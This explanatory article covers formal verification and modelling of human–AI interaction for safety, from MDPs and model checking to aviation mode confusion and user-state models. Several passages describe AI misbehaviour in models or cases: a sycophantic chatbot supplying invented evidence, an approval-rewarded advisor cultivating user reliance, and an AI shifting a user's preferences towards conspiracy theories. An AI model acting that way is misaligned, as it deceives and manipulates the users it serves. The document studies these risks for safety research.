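# Formal models of human–AI interaction for safety: states, policies, user responses and what they can verify

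## What it means to model a user and an AI as one system

Formal models of human–AI interaction describe mathematically how a person and an AI system affect each other over repeated exchanges. They treat the two as a single system whose state changes with every message. Researchers use these models to work out whether the system can reach a harmful state and what the AI could do to prevent it. The methods come mostly from control theory, which engineers use to keep aircraft and cars from colliding, and from formal verification, the branch of computer science for proving that programs and machines behave as required.

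*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child, alone at home, who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot checks that there is a microwave, then tells the child to pour a quarter of a cup of kernels into a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for about four minutes. Neither of them mentions what the bowl is made of, and a metal one can spark and start a fire. The replies are unobjectionable as text, so a filter that grades each one for dangerous content would not block any of them. The danger comes from an ordinary instruction combined with what the child then does in the kitchen. The remedy is for the chatbot to specify a microwave-safe bowl when it gives the instruction.

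Bajcsy and Fisac also gave the finished conversation to GPT-4 and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 pointed to the unspecified bowl, the lack of venting and the cooking time. They offer this as anecdotal evidence that language models can recognise common-sense hazards, though GPT-4 assessed the conversation only after the user had put the bowl in the microwave.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar real case. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him and stayed for three weeks. His physicians never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him, and the case can't establish how much the chatbot contributed. When the physicians asked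 ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. The injury also depended on the man consuming bromide for three months, which nobody could have learned from inspecting the reply alone.

An AI that answers correctly on its own can also fail to help a user reach the correct answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK had to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenario directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than a control group who mostly used search engines and familiar websites. Users often left out symptoms or failed to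 take up the model's correct suggestions. Newer models may narrow this gap, but testing the AI on its own cannot measure it.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable chatbot behaviour, scores the reply to a user's opening message. It adds a second test for longer conversations because many harmful behaviours first appear later. This test uses 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation comes after the opening turn. The researchers selected conversations with this pattern, so their number does not show how common the pattern is.

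One might object that a user is always free to ignore a chatbot. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, replies that this freedom belongs to a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a relationship. A driver starts by asking an assistant for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. Oberman represents reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and updates it each round:

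ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the person eventually follows the advice two-thirds of the time. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it leaves out the driver who infers from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and picks a third route. Even so, under this equation the advisor's best strategy can depend on how long the relationship lasts. In one example, an advisor rewarded for the user's approval does best by never cultivating reliance when sessions last fifteen rounds, but by cultivating it when they last sixteen.

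### States, actions and trajectories

In a model that treats a user and an AI as one system, the *state* is everything the model includes about the world, the AI and the user at one moment. For the popcorn conversation, it would have to include the material of the bowl and whether the child knows about metal in microwaves. An *action* is what an agent does in one turn. The AI's action is usually a reply, while the user's may be a message or a physical act, such as closing the microwave door. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on what the agent knows. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over successive turns.

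The most common way to combine these pieces is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification program Storm, defines an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function, and labels that mark states of interest. For a state s and an action a available in s, the transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. When the action is an AI's reply, these probabilities contain the *user-response model*, which describes how the user's state and actions change after an AI output.

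"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is a strong simplification for people. If a model has one state called "reliance", it assigns the same probabilities of what happens next to someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year and someone who started yesterday. A modeller who finds that implausible can add the duration of reliance to the state, but this creates many more states and probabilities to estimate.

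An MDP leaves the AI's choices unspecified. A policy determines how the AI chooses, based on either the current state alone or the history as well. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every finite trajectory has a definite probability. Bajcsy and Fisac also leave the user's choices unspecified, setting limits on what the user may do without assigning probabilities within those limits.

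A *safety property* is a requirement that something harmful never happens, or does not happen within a stated number of turns. Temporal logic can express such requirements exactly. The states that count as harm form the *failure set*. Bajcsy and Fisac limit this set to violations of a person's critical needs, such as physical injury or financial ruin, and exclude preferences that an AI may trade off against one another. *Reachability* is whether, or with what probability, the system can get from one state to another. In an MDP this depends on the policy, so the probability of reaching the failure set ranges from a minimum under the best AI policy to a maximum under the worst.

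### A three-state example

A small MDP shows how these definitions fit together. The user is in one of three states: ordinary use, reliance or harm. At each turn the AI either *agrees* with what the user expresses or *redirects* the user, for instance towards another point of view or another person. A user who enters the harm state stays there. The probabilities below are invented for the calculation.

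| Current state | AI action | Next: ordinary use | Next: reliance | Next: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Agree | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ordinary use | Redirect | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Reliance | Agree | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reliance | Redirect | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Harm | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. The failure set contains the single state "harm".

Suppose the AI redirects on the first turn that the user is in reliance and agrees on every other turn. In one possible trajectory, the user starts in ordinary use, the AI agrees, and the user stays in ordinary use (probability 0.8). The AI agrees again and the user moves to reliance (0.2). The AI then redirects, but the user remains in reliance (0.55). On the fourth turn the AI agrees and the user moves to harm (0.2). Under this policy, the trajectory has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.0176. The chance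 of harm within four turns is larger because other trajectories also lead there. The policy needs memory because it redirects on the third turn and agrees on the fourth, although the user is in reliance on both.

The zeros in the first two rows reproduce the popcorn problem. No action from ordinary use leads to harm on the next turn, so a check that looks one turn ahead passes both. But harm can still occur in two turns, through reliance.

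Some evidence suggests that the example's structure is reasonable, but it does not support the specific numbers. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested five artificial personas on a single platform. It found that harm arose most often when supportive replies mirrored the user's feelings and so normalised harmful beliefs or behaviour, and it recommends boundary-setting and redirection. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 12 transcripts from users of companion chatbots, each containing at least one sign of relational harm, and found that dependence and negative emotions tended to occur alongside emotional overreliance. Because this sample was small and selected for harm, it cannot establish that reliance comes first or how often it turns into something worse.

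The published model closest to the example is more elaborate. It appears in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) and has five user stages, from treating the chatbot as a tool, through attributing thoughts and feelings to it, to letting it displace human relationships. The AI chooses among five types of reply, and the transition probabilities vary with the user's profile. Picano and Niyato tested their method of choosing replies in simulation. They used real messages only to check how well a program could extract signs of attachment from text.

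Picano and Niyato also drop the table's implicit assumption that the AI can see which state the user is in. A chatbot sees only messages, and "What should I do next?" could come from a user in ordinary use or from one deep in reliance. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of observations and a rule that links them to the hidden states. The AI must then choose its actions using only past observations and its own past actions, which it can condense into a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states the user may be in.

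In simple cases, one can compute how much hidden information lowers the chance of success. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players gather fruit before a raven arrives. In a version where someone secretly steals fruit before the start, the best winning probability is about 0.666 for a player who sees the whole state and 0.660 for one who does not. The difference is small in this game but may not be small in a conversation. Hidden information also makes the computation much harder. No algorithm can settle every reachability question about POMDPs, so the available tools search for upper and lower bounds.

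### Proof, simulation and monitoring

Researchers can examine such a system in three ways, and the word "verified" sometimes blurs them together.

A proof about a model covers every trajectory that the model allows. For MDPs the usual tool is probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes this as specifying a property in temporal logic and checking it against the model by algorithm. The program solves equations that link each state's value to the values of its successors, without simulating individual conversations. The result depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, and a person's tendency to become reliant on a chatbot is much harder to measure than the behavior of a die. Even uncertainty about a die can change the result substantially. In the full board game, with about 22,500 states, Volk and colleagues obtain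 a best winning probability of 0.6314. When they let each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the answer ranges from 0.4315 if the die works against the players to 0.7961 if it works for them.

Simulation draws random trajectories from the model and counts how often the property holds. Enough runs give an estimate with a margin of error. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this statistical model checking and recommend it for models with no open choices and a limited time span. In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) applied it to therapy. They built linked state machines for patient and therapist, took the transition probabilities from annotated counselling dialogues, and compared three strategies for the therapist. The probability that a session ended with the patient in a sufficiently positive mood was 0.20–0.29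 when the therapist always chose the move that most improved the patient's mood, 0.17–0.26 when the therapist chose at random, and 0.10–0.19 when the therapist followed the frequencies in the data. The first two ranges overlap considerably, so the first strategy's advantage over random choice is less certain than the midpoints suggest. Because the strategy closest to actual counsellors scored lowest, the team doubted whether mood was the right thing to maximise.

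Simulation can also miss rare events. The four-turn path to harm traced above would be missing from about 17% of batches of 100 simulated conversations, but a model checker would always take it into account. A language model can replace the table and play the user, but its responses still need to be checked against those of real people. In Bean and colleagues' medical scenarios, patients simulated by a language model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did.

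A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks, during a live interaction, whether a property holds or is about to fail. Unlike a proof or a simulation, it deals with an actual user, but it has only one trajectory, up to the present turn, and only the part of it that appears in the data. In the popcorn conversation, its input would include the message "Done" but nothing about the state of the bowl. To detect that harm is about to happen, it also needs a model to predict what comes next. Bajcsy and Fisac add that detecting danger achieves little unless the system can also work out what the AI should do instead.

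The user-response model is usually the weakest part of a combined user–AI model. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which deals with people who share control with automation, such as drivers using assistance systems, describes human cognition as variable, context-dependent and only partly observable, and calls building human models that can support formal guarantees a major challenge. A correctly proved theorem about the three-state table could still be wrong about every real user if the table misdescribes how users respond. Simulating the table would reproduce that error and add sampling error. Live data could reveal it, for example by showing that users move from ordinary use to reliance after half of the AI's agreeing replies rather than a fifth, but only if researchers had a dependable way to recognise reliance in what people write.

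## Checking human operators and machines as finite automata

By the late 1990s, aviation researchers were writing very small formal models of human operators. These models represent the machine as a *finite automaton*, which has a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each event, and the operator's idea of the machine as a second automaton. Neither contains probabilities. A model checker runs the two together and searches every state they can reach for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

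Many of these disagreements concern modes. An autopilot, for example, has separate modes for climbing and for holding an altitude, and the same control can have different effects in each. *Mode confusion* occurs when the machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes.

### A missed altitude in the MD-88

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to level the aircraft off there. At about 4,000 feet the captain changed the climb setting. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off by itself, and in doing so it disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain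 adjusted the vertical speed wheel. The autopilot resumed the climb but was no longer set to level off at 5,000 feet, and the only warning was a display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and the aircraft eventually levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby's model describes the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pitch mode can be climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude. A third variable represents the pilot's belief that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. This belief changes only when the pilot presses the capture button or the aircraft reaches the altitude, so it doesn't change when the autopilot starts levelling off. The model leaves out speeds and climb rates.

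The requirement is that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop exactly when capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off. The checker needed 0.24 seconds to find a way to break it:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a stop | Requirement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Set climb rate | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Set climb rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
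| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Set climb rate | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and Palmer had found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the checker found a second mismatch. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it to work. Rushby corrected that, and the checker found a third mismatch, in which a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off would believe that capture was cancelled although the aircraft was still levelling off. After one more change, the checker found no errors. The final design can reach seven of the 16 combinations of values that the three variables allow.

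Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. The mismatches returned. They disappeared again after Rushby added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the pilot check it before every action, and required agreement only after the pilot acted. Operators can't predict what a machine will do if its display doesn't show the relevant state. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann, who found this defect in an autopilot in service.

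Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and offered it as a demonstration of the method. Some of its inaccuracies are harmless. For instance, it allows the aircraft to arrive at an altitude before coming near it, which is physically impossible. This extra behaviour is harmless because if no path in the model violates a safety property, then no path in a system with only some of the model's behaviours does either. Leaving out something that real pilots do or believe is more serious, because the missing behaviour may be the one that leads to a violation.

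Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby suggests taking a plausible one from training materials or human-factors experts. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes another proposal, which starts from questionnaires and refines the result into the smallest safe mental model. Wang and Pinto still consider it a challenge to extract an accurate model from a real operator.

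### Task models and inserted errors

In Rushby's model, the pilot can press any button at any time. A *task model* limits these actions by listing what the operator should do and under what conditions. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a language for writing task models. Each model breaks goals into activities and activities into single actions, with conditions for when an activity may start, repeat or finish. A program then translates the task model into input for a model checker.

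Their main example is a car with cruise control approaching a traffic light. The safety property is that the car never reaches the intersection moving while the light is red. The checker found a violation in which the driver follows the task model throughout:

1. The driver accelerates to a moderate speed, switches on the cruise control and takes their foot off the pedal.
2. A car wants to merge, so the driver speeds up to let it in behind.
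3. The light turns yellow. The driver releases the pedal to roll to a stop, and feels the car slow down.
4. The car slows only to its cruising speed and enters the intersection on red.

The team added an indicator light for the cruise control and had the modelled driver check it before rolling to a stop, after which the property held. The checker had found the original problem only because the modelled driver does not remember switching on the cruise control. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that a driver model with this memory would have prevented the discovery. Making the modelled user more competent can therefore make a failed check pass without any change to the car.

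A list of correct actions also cannot show what happens when an operator makes a slip. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) insert slips automatically. At each step, the operator may perform the correct action, omit it, repeat it or perform any other available action. The analyst limits the number of errors in the whole task, because an operator who could make unlimited errors would not be following a task.

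They tested this on a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. Its X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current of its electron mode and needs a spreader in front of the beam. Firing at X-ray power without the spreader can be lethal. With an operator who makes no errors, the checker visited 1,648 states and confirmed that the machine never fires this way.

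The design failed when the model permitted one operator error. The operator wants electron mode but presses "X" instead of "E", notices the wrong treatment data on the screen, goes back and presses "E". This correction creates the danger, because the spreader moves out of the way at once while the beam takes time to power down. The screen shows that the beam is ready, the operator fires, and the patient receives an unshielded X-ray dose. The repaired design withholds the "ready" signal until the beam reaches the right power. It passed with one, two, three and four permitted errors, and the checker visited 114,708 states in the one-error case.

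That result covers errors in what actions the operator takes, but not errors of timing, such as waiting too long or acting too soon. A successful check also doesn't cover what operators do when the task model has no next action, because the checker stops exploring that path. Real operators would restart, improvise or give up, and any of these could be dangerous.

### Errors from attention and memory

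Inserted errors show which slips would be dangerous, but not why people would make them. *Cognitive models* derive errors from assumptions about how people think. Curzon, Blandford and their colleagues model a user who has goals, beliefs about the device and information from its display, and who chooses actions based on these. One error that emerges is the *post-completion error*, in which someone achieves the main goal and forgets a remaining step, such as taking the change from a vending machine after getting the snack. The designer can have the machine return the change first. But a machine that dictates the order of actions can cause other errors when users expect a different order.

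In *Verification-guided modelling of salience and cognitive load*, Rukšėnas, Back, Curzon and Blandford (2009) compared such a model with experimental data. They wrote rules for how strongly a cue stands out and how much a person has to keep in mind, then verified the interface of a fire engine dispatch task under those rules. Where the results differed from how participants behaved, they could refine the rules. This tests a user model much better than asking whether it seems plausible, but success on one dispatch task does not show that the rules work elsewhere.

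Bolton and colleagues point out that cognitive models miss any error whose mechanism the modeller has not included. Wang and Pinto add that the complexity of these models makes them harder to verify than task models. The richest ones are not ready for verification. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, notes that Soar and ACT-R, two long-established computer models of human reasoning and memory, lack the formal definitions that verification tools need. Researchers have formalised parts of them, but with simplifications that tie each version to its own case study.

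### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these methods depend on a *behavioural assumption*, a stated limit on what the user may do. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when such an assumption is wrong. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract an unwanted MCAS movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in its safety recommendations of September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by producing the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of that failure, which include a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The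 crews in the accidents faced several alerts at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reached a similar conclusion in its 2019 final report on the first crash. It found that the assumptions about crew response were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect, and that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly. In Rushby's terms, the machine had a behaviour missing from the pilots' mental model.

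The MCAS safety assessment was conventional and did not model the pilot as an automaton, but model checking would not have removed the difficulty. If the pilot's automaton can only respond correctly to an MCAS movement, the checker will never examine what happens when the pilot does something else.

### State explosion and open-ended language

Letting the modelled operator do more makes a check more informative, but it also requires more computation. The joint state combines the states of the machine, the operator and the surroundings, so each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of combinations. Researchers call this *state explosion*. In the radiation example, permitting a single error raised the number of states about seventyfold, although the design also changed slightly. In separate tests on tasks of one or two actions, Bolton and colleagues found that the number of states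 grew roughly exponentially with the number of permitted errors. The check of a two-action task with 16 available actions and eight permitted errors ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB. With exponential growth, even a large increase in memory would allow only a few more errors.

Model checkers can handle very large numbers of states if the structure is favourable, and some of the 2011 benchmarks had more than half a trillion. Numerical data is harder to handle. In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) studied a programmable pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Even a simplified model of the pump came close to the limit of a high-end desktop computer of the time. They also found that a task model can reduce the computation a check needs, because it rules out everything the operator is not supposed to do.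 This reduction is only as trustworthy as the assumption that operators follow the task model.

These problems are worse in conversation. Rushby's pilot has four possible actions, while a chatbot user with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words can write 10³⁰ different strings of ten words. Most of them are nonsense, but the rest are still too many for any model checker to go through one by one. The modeller has to group messages into a few kinds, such as "asks for advice" or "reports a symptom", and a proof then covers sequences of these kinds. The proof applies to an actual conversation only if each message is in the right group and messages in the same group have the same effect. Modellers can choose the groups by hand or learn them from data, but neither method guarantees that both conditions hold.

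It is also unclear what would count as an error. Pressing "X" is a slip because the operator's task calls for "E", but most conversations have no prescribed next message that a user could omit or repeat. Medical advice comes closer, since a user can leave out a symptom, but the model would need a list of the symptoms that matter in each case. And as Askarpour observes of people working beside robots, nobody can foresee everything a person might do.

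The machine is also hard to specify. An autopilot's designers can list its modes, but a language model's next reply can depend on the whole conversation. A modeller could be conservative and allow every possible reply and every possible user reaction, as Rushby did with the physics of the aircraft. The checker would then almost always find a path to harm, just as a pilot can always cause a crash in Bolton and colleagues' example. To get a useful answer, the modeller has to limit what the user may do, then ask whether the AI has a policy that avoids harm whatever the user does within those limits.

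## The joint state of the world, the AI and the user

A formal model needs a state that can describe a conversation before we can use it to analyze whether an AI can avoid harm. Bajcsy and Fisac define this state as z = [s, zᴬᴵ, zᴴ]. The world state s describes the surroundings, such as a kitchen and a bowl. The AI's internal state zᴬᴵ represents its current understanding of the interaction. For a chatbot, zᴬᴵ can be the numerical encoding that a language model computes from the conversation so far. The user's internal state zᴴ represents the user's current beliefs and intentions.

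Each part has its own update equation:

s(next) = fˢ(s, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ)

zᴴ(next) = fᴴ(zᴴ, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ, oᴴ)

zᴬᴵ(next) = fᴬᴵ(zᴬᴵ, aᴬᴵ, aᴴ, oᴬᴵ)

Here aᴬᴵ and aᴴ are the actions of the AI and the user, and oᴬᴵ and oᴴ are what each observes of the world outside the conversation. The AI's observations might come from web pages or sensors, while the user's come from everything else in their life. For example, a friend who phones during the conversation is part of s, and the user observes the call through oᴴ.

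Each agent chooses its action based on its own internal state, and neither can observe all of z. In general, the AI knows neither the user's internal state nor the rule by which the user acts. It also observes less of the user's actions than the third equation suggests. Bajcsy and Fisac count an online purchase as a user action, alongside messages and thumbs-up ratings, but a chatbot would normally see only the messages and ratings. A modeller therefore has to pass the AI only the visible part of aᴴ and let any other trace of the user's action reach it through oᴬᴵ.

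The AI has to plan with zᴬᴵ alone, so zᴬᴵ must summarise everything the AI has learned about the parts it can't see. Control theorists call such a summary an *information state*. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) requires an information state to contain enough to evaluate the agent's performance and to predict the next information state. An agent with an information state can plan without the full history. A belief state meets both conditions.

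Bajcsy and Fisac treat zᴬᴵ as an information state that implicitly encodes the set of worlds that are possible given what the AI knows and the set of possible internal states of the user. These sets are enough to answer worst-case questions. To calculate that harm has a 5% chance, the AI would also need a probability for each possibility, as in a belief state.

We don't know whether a given real language model meets the two conditions. The model computes its encoding from the conversation, but training doesn't guarantee that the encoding keeps every detail that will matter later. The sets of states the AI considers possible must also include the true state. If the bowl is metal but the AI never considers that, every kitchen it considers possible will look safe.

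The AI's internal state also determines which user actions the analysis considers. Bajcsy and Fisac call these actions *allowable*, and suggest that a model might exclude a harmful action if the user, as far as the AI can tell, knows its consequences. For example, the action of the child microwaving a metal bowl is allowable before the chatbot explains that metal can start a fire, but the modeller may exclude it afterwards.

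### One conversational turn

Suppose the child has just poured the kernels into a metal bowl and asked what to do next. In the equations, each agent acts on the internal state it has at the start of a step, so the child can't respond to a reply within the same step. One conversational turn therefore takes two steps. The chatbot replies in step 1 while the child waits, and the child acts in step 2 while the chatbot waits.

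| Quantity | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, s | Metal bowl on the counter | Unchanged | Covered metal bowl in the microwave |
| User, zᴴ | Wants popcorn, waits for instructions | Plans to cover the bowl and microwave it | Wants to know the cooking time |
| AI, zᴬᴵ | The bowl may be metal, glass or plastic | Also records its own instruction | A bowl of unknown material is in the microwave |
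| AI's action, aᴬᴵ | – | Tells the child to cover the bowl and microwave it | None |
| User's action, aᴴ | – | None | Moves the bowl and types "Done" |
| User's observation, oᴴ | – | Sees the bowl | Sees the bowl and the microwave |
| AI's observation, oᴬᴵ | – | None | None |

In step 1, the reply changes the child's plan but not the kitchen. The child then changes the kitchen in step 2 by acting on that plan. If the chatbot had specified a microwave-safe bowl, the first difference would have appeared in the child's internal state, zᴴ, which the chatbot could not observe. By the end, the true state contains a fire hazard, but the AI's internal state contains only the possibility of one, so a definition of harm has to specify which state it refers to.

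### What other models track about the user

Bajcsy and Fisac leave the contents of zᴴ open, but calculating anything requires choosing specific variables. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) track the user's belief about a single fact. Picano and Niyato track a stage of attachment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) track the user's preferences. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) track how strongly past messages still influence each speaker.

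| User's state | Model | Hidden | Observed | Harms it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about one fact | Chandra and colleagues | How confident the user is | The opinion the user states each round | Near-certainty about something false |
| Stage of attachment | Picano and Niyato | The current stage | Four yes-or-no cues in each message | Displacement of human relationships |
| Preferences | Carroll and colleagues | Whatever shapes the user's judgements | Not specified; in practice, clicks or other feedback | Influence that the user would have rejected beforehand |
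| Accumulated influence | Mehta and colleagues | The remaining influence of earlier messages | Whether each message endorses a delusion | More frequent delusional messages |

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the fact might be whether vaccines are safe. Each round, the user states an opinion drawn at random from their belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, true or invented, and the user updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, their state is a single number, which measures how sure they are. If the user suspects sycophancy, their state also includes a belief about how sycophantic the chatbot is. Two users who are equally sure about vaccines can therefore react differently to the same reply if one of them distrusts the chatbot. Neither version of the state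 includes loneliness or dependence.

Picano and Niyato's stages can represent dependence, but the AI has to infer which stage the user is in. A program checks each message for whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social counterpart, discloses something vulnerable, or shows that the chatbot is displacing other people. These cues leave a lot of uncertainty even in simulation, where in one setting the stage the AI considered most probable was wrong in 44% of turns, and in about 66% when the AI used only the latest message.

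There is some support for treating attachment as a sequence. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes users' relationships with companion chatbots in three stages: experimentation, escalation and bonding. However, it adapted these stages from a theory of human relationships, so its analysis started from a sequence. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to growing attachment, separates three tendencies that a single scale would combine. Users may attribute a mind to the chatbot, bond with it emotionally, or hand decisions over to it and substitute it for other people. Singh and colleagues note that these tendencies often occur together. A language model plays the users, so the test can't measure how often real people show one tendency without the others.

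Evidence from real users gives another reason to doubt a single scale. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people grew more attached to AI designed to seek a relationship even as they found it less appealing. A single number for "the relationship" could not represent both changes. According to the paper, novelty also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens, so rising attachment alone does not establish harm. A model can instead use several numbers, as Dettori and colleagues do to describe their therapy patient's emotions along three dimensions.

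Carroll and colleagues use the symbol θ for everything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state s′ and the person's next θ′, given the current s and θ and the AI's action a. In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. The model represents this change exactly, but Carroll and colleagues point out that including θ in the state doesn't settle whether Bob has been harmed. That depends on whether his earlier or later rating counts.

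Mehta and colleagues' state has four numbers, for the influence of the user and the chatbot on themselves and on each other. Each number z follows the same rule:

z(next) = e^(−λ)(z + u)

Here u counts the new delusional messages from the source of the influence, and λ sets how fast their influence fades. If influence halves every turn, e^(−λ) = 0.5, and a single delusional message contributes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three turns. If a new one arrives every turn, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, approaching 1. Because the decay is exponential, the model needs to store only the running total, whereas most other patterns of fading would require storing when each message arrived.

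The running totals reset to zero at the start of each conversation, so last week's conversation can't influence today's. The observed labels also describe only what the messages express, not how firmly the user believes a delusion or how much distress it causes.

### When a compressed state is Markov

All these models represent a person with a few variables. The resulting state is Markov only if no information it leaves out would help predict its next value.

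Mathematicians call the exact version of this condition *lumpability*. Under the definition in *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026), a Markov chain's states can be merged into groups if all states within a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives the example of a weather model with rain, snow and sun. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because sun is equally likely to follow either. When an AI chooses actions, the condition has to hold for every action. The modeller must also avoid merging harmful states with harmless ones.

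In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They reduce the full transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and assume these facts form a Markov state.

Two transcripts that share the same facts may still give slightly different probabilities for the next state. If the absolute differences, summed over all possible next states, never exceed η, the upper bound on the probability of harm within T steps rises by at most Tη/2. With η = 0.02, the increase is at most 0.01 over one step but can reach 0.5 over 50 steps, which can make a guarantee about a long conversation useless.

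Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state and action are known. In a simulated file system with all the chosen facts, none of the 15 state–action pairs with enough data failed the test. When they deleted the fact recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation, four of seven pairs failed. The test looks back only one step and covers only situations that occur often, so Baheri and Wei conclude that it can refute a choice of facts but never certify one. Users are probably harder to summarize as a set of facts than file systems, because much of what shapes their responses happened before the conversation or outside it.

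### Leaving out contact with friends

In the three-state example from the first section, a user in reliance had a 0.20 chance of moving to harm each time the AI agreed. Suppose this number is an average over two equally large groups. The chance is 0.05 for users who regularly see friends and 0.35 for isolated users. These numbers are also invented. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the AI always agrees, nobody returns to ordinary use, and users' contact with friends does not change.

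| | Harm within 1 turn | Harm within 5 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without the friends variable | 20% | 67% |
| Users who see friends | 5% | 23% |
| Isolated users | 35% | 88% |
| Actual average | 20% | 56% |

The prediction is right on average for the first turn, but after five turns it is too high on average and much too low for isolated users. Isolated users tend to come to harm early, so the share of users with friends grows among those still in reliance. After three turns without harm, about 76% of those still in reliance have friends, and the average risk for the whole group on the next turn is about 12% rather than 20%. The user's history helps predict what happens next even when the model's state is known, so the state is not Markov.

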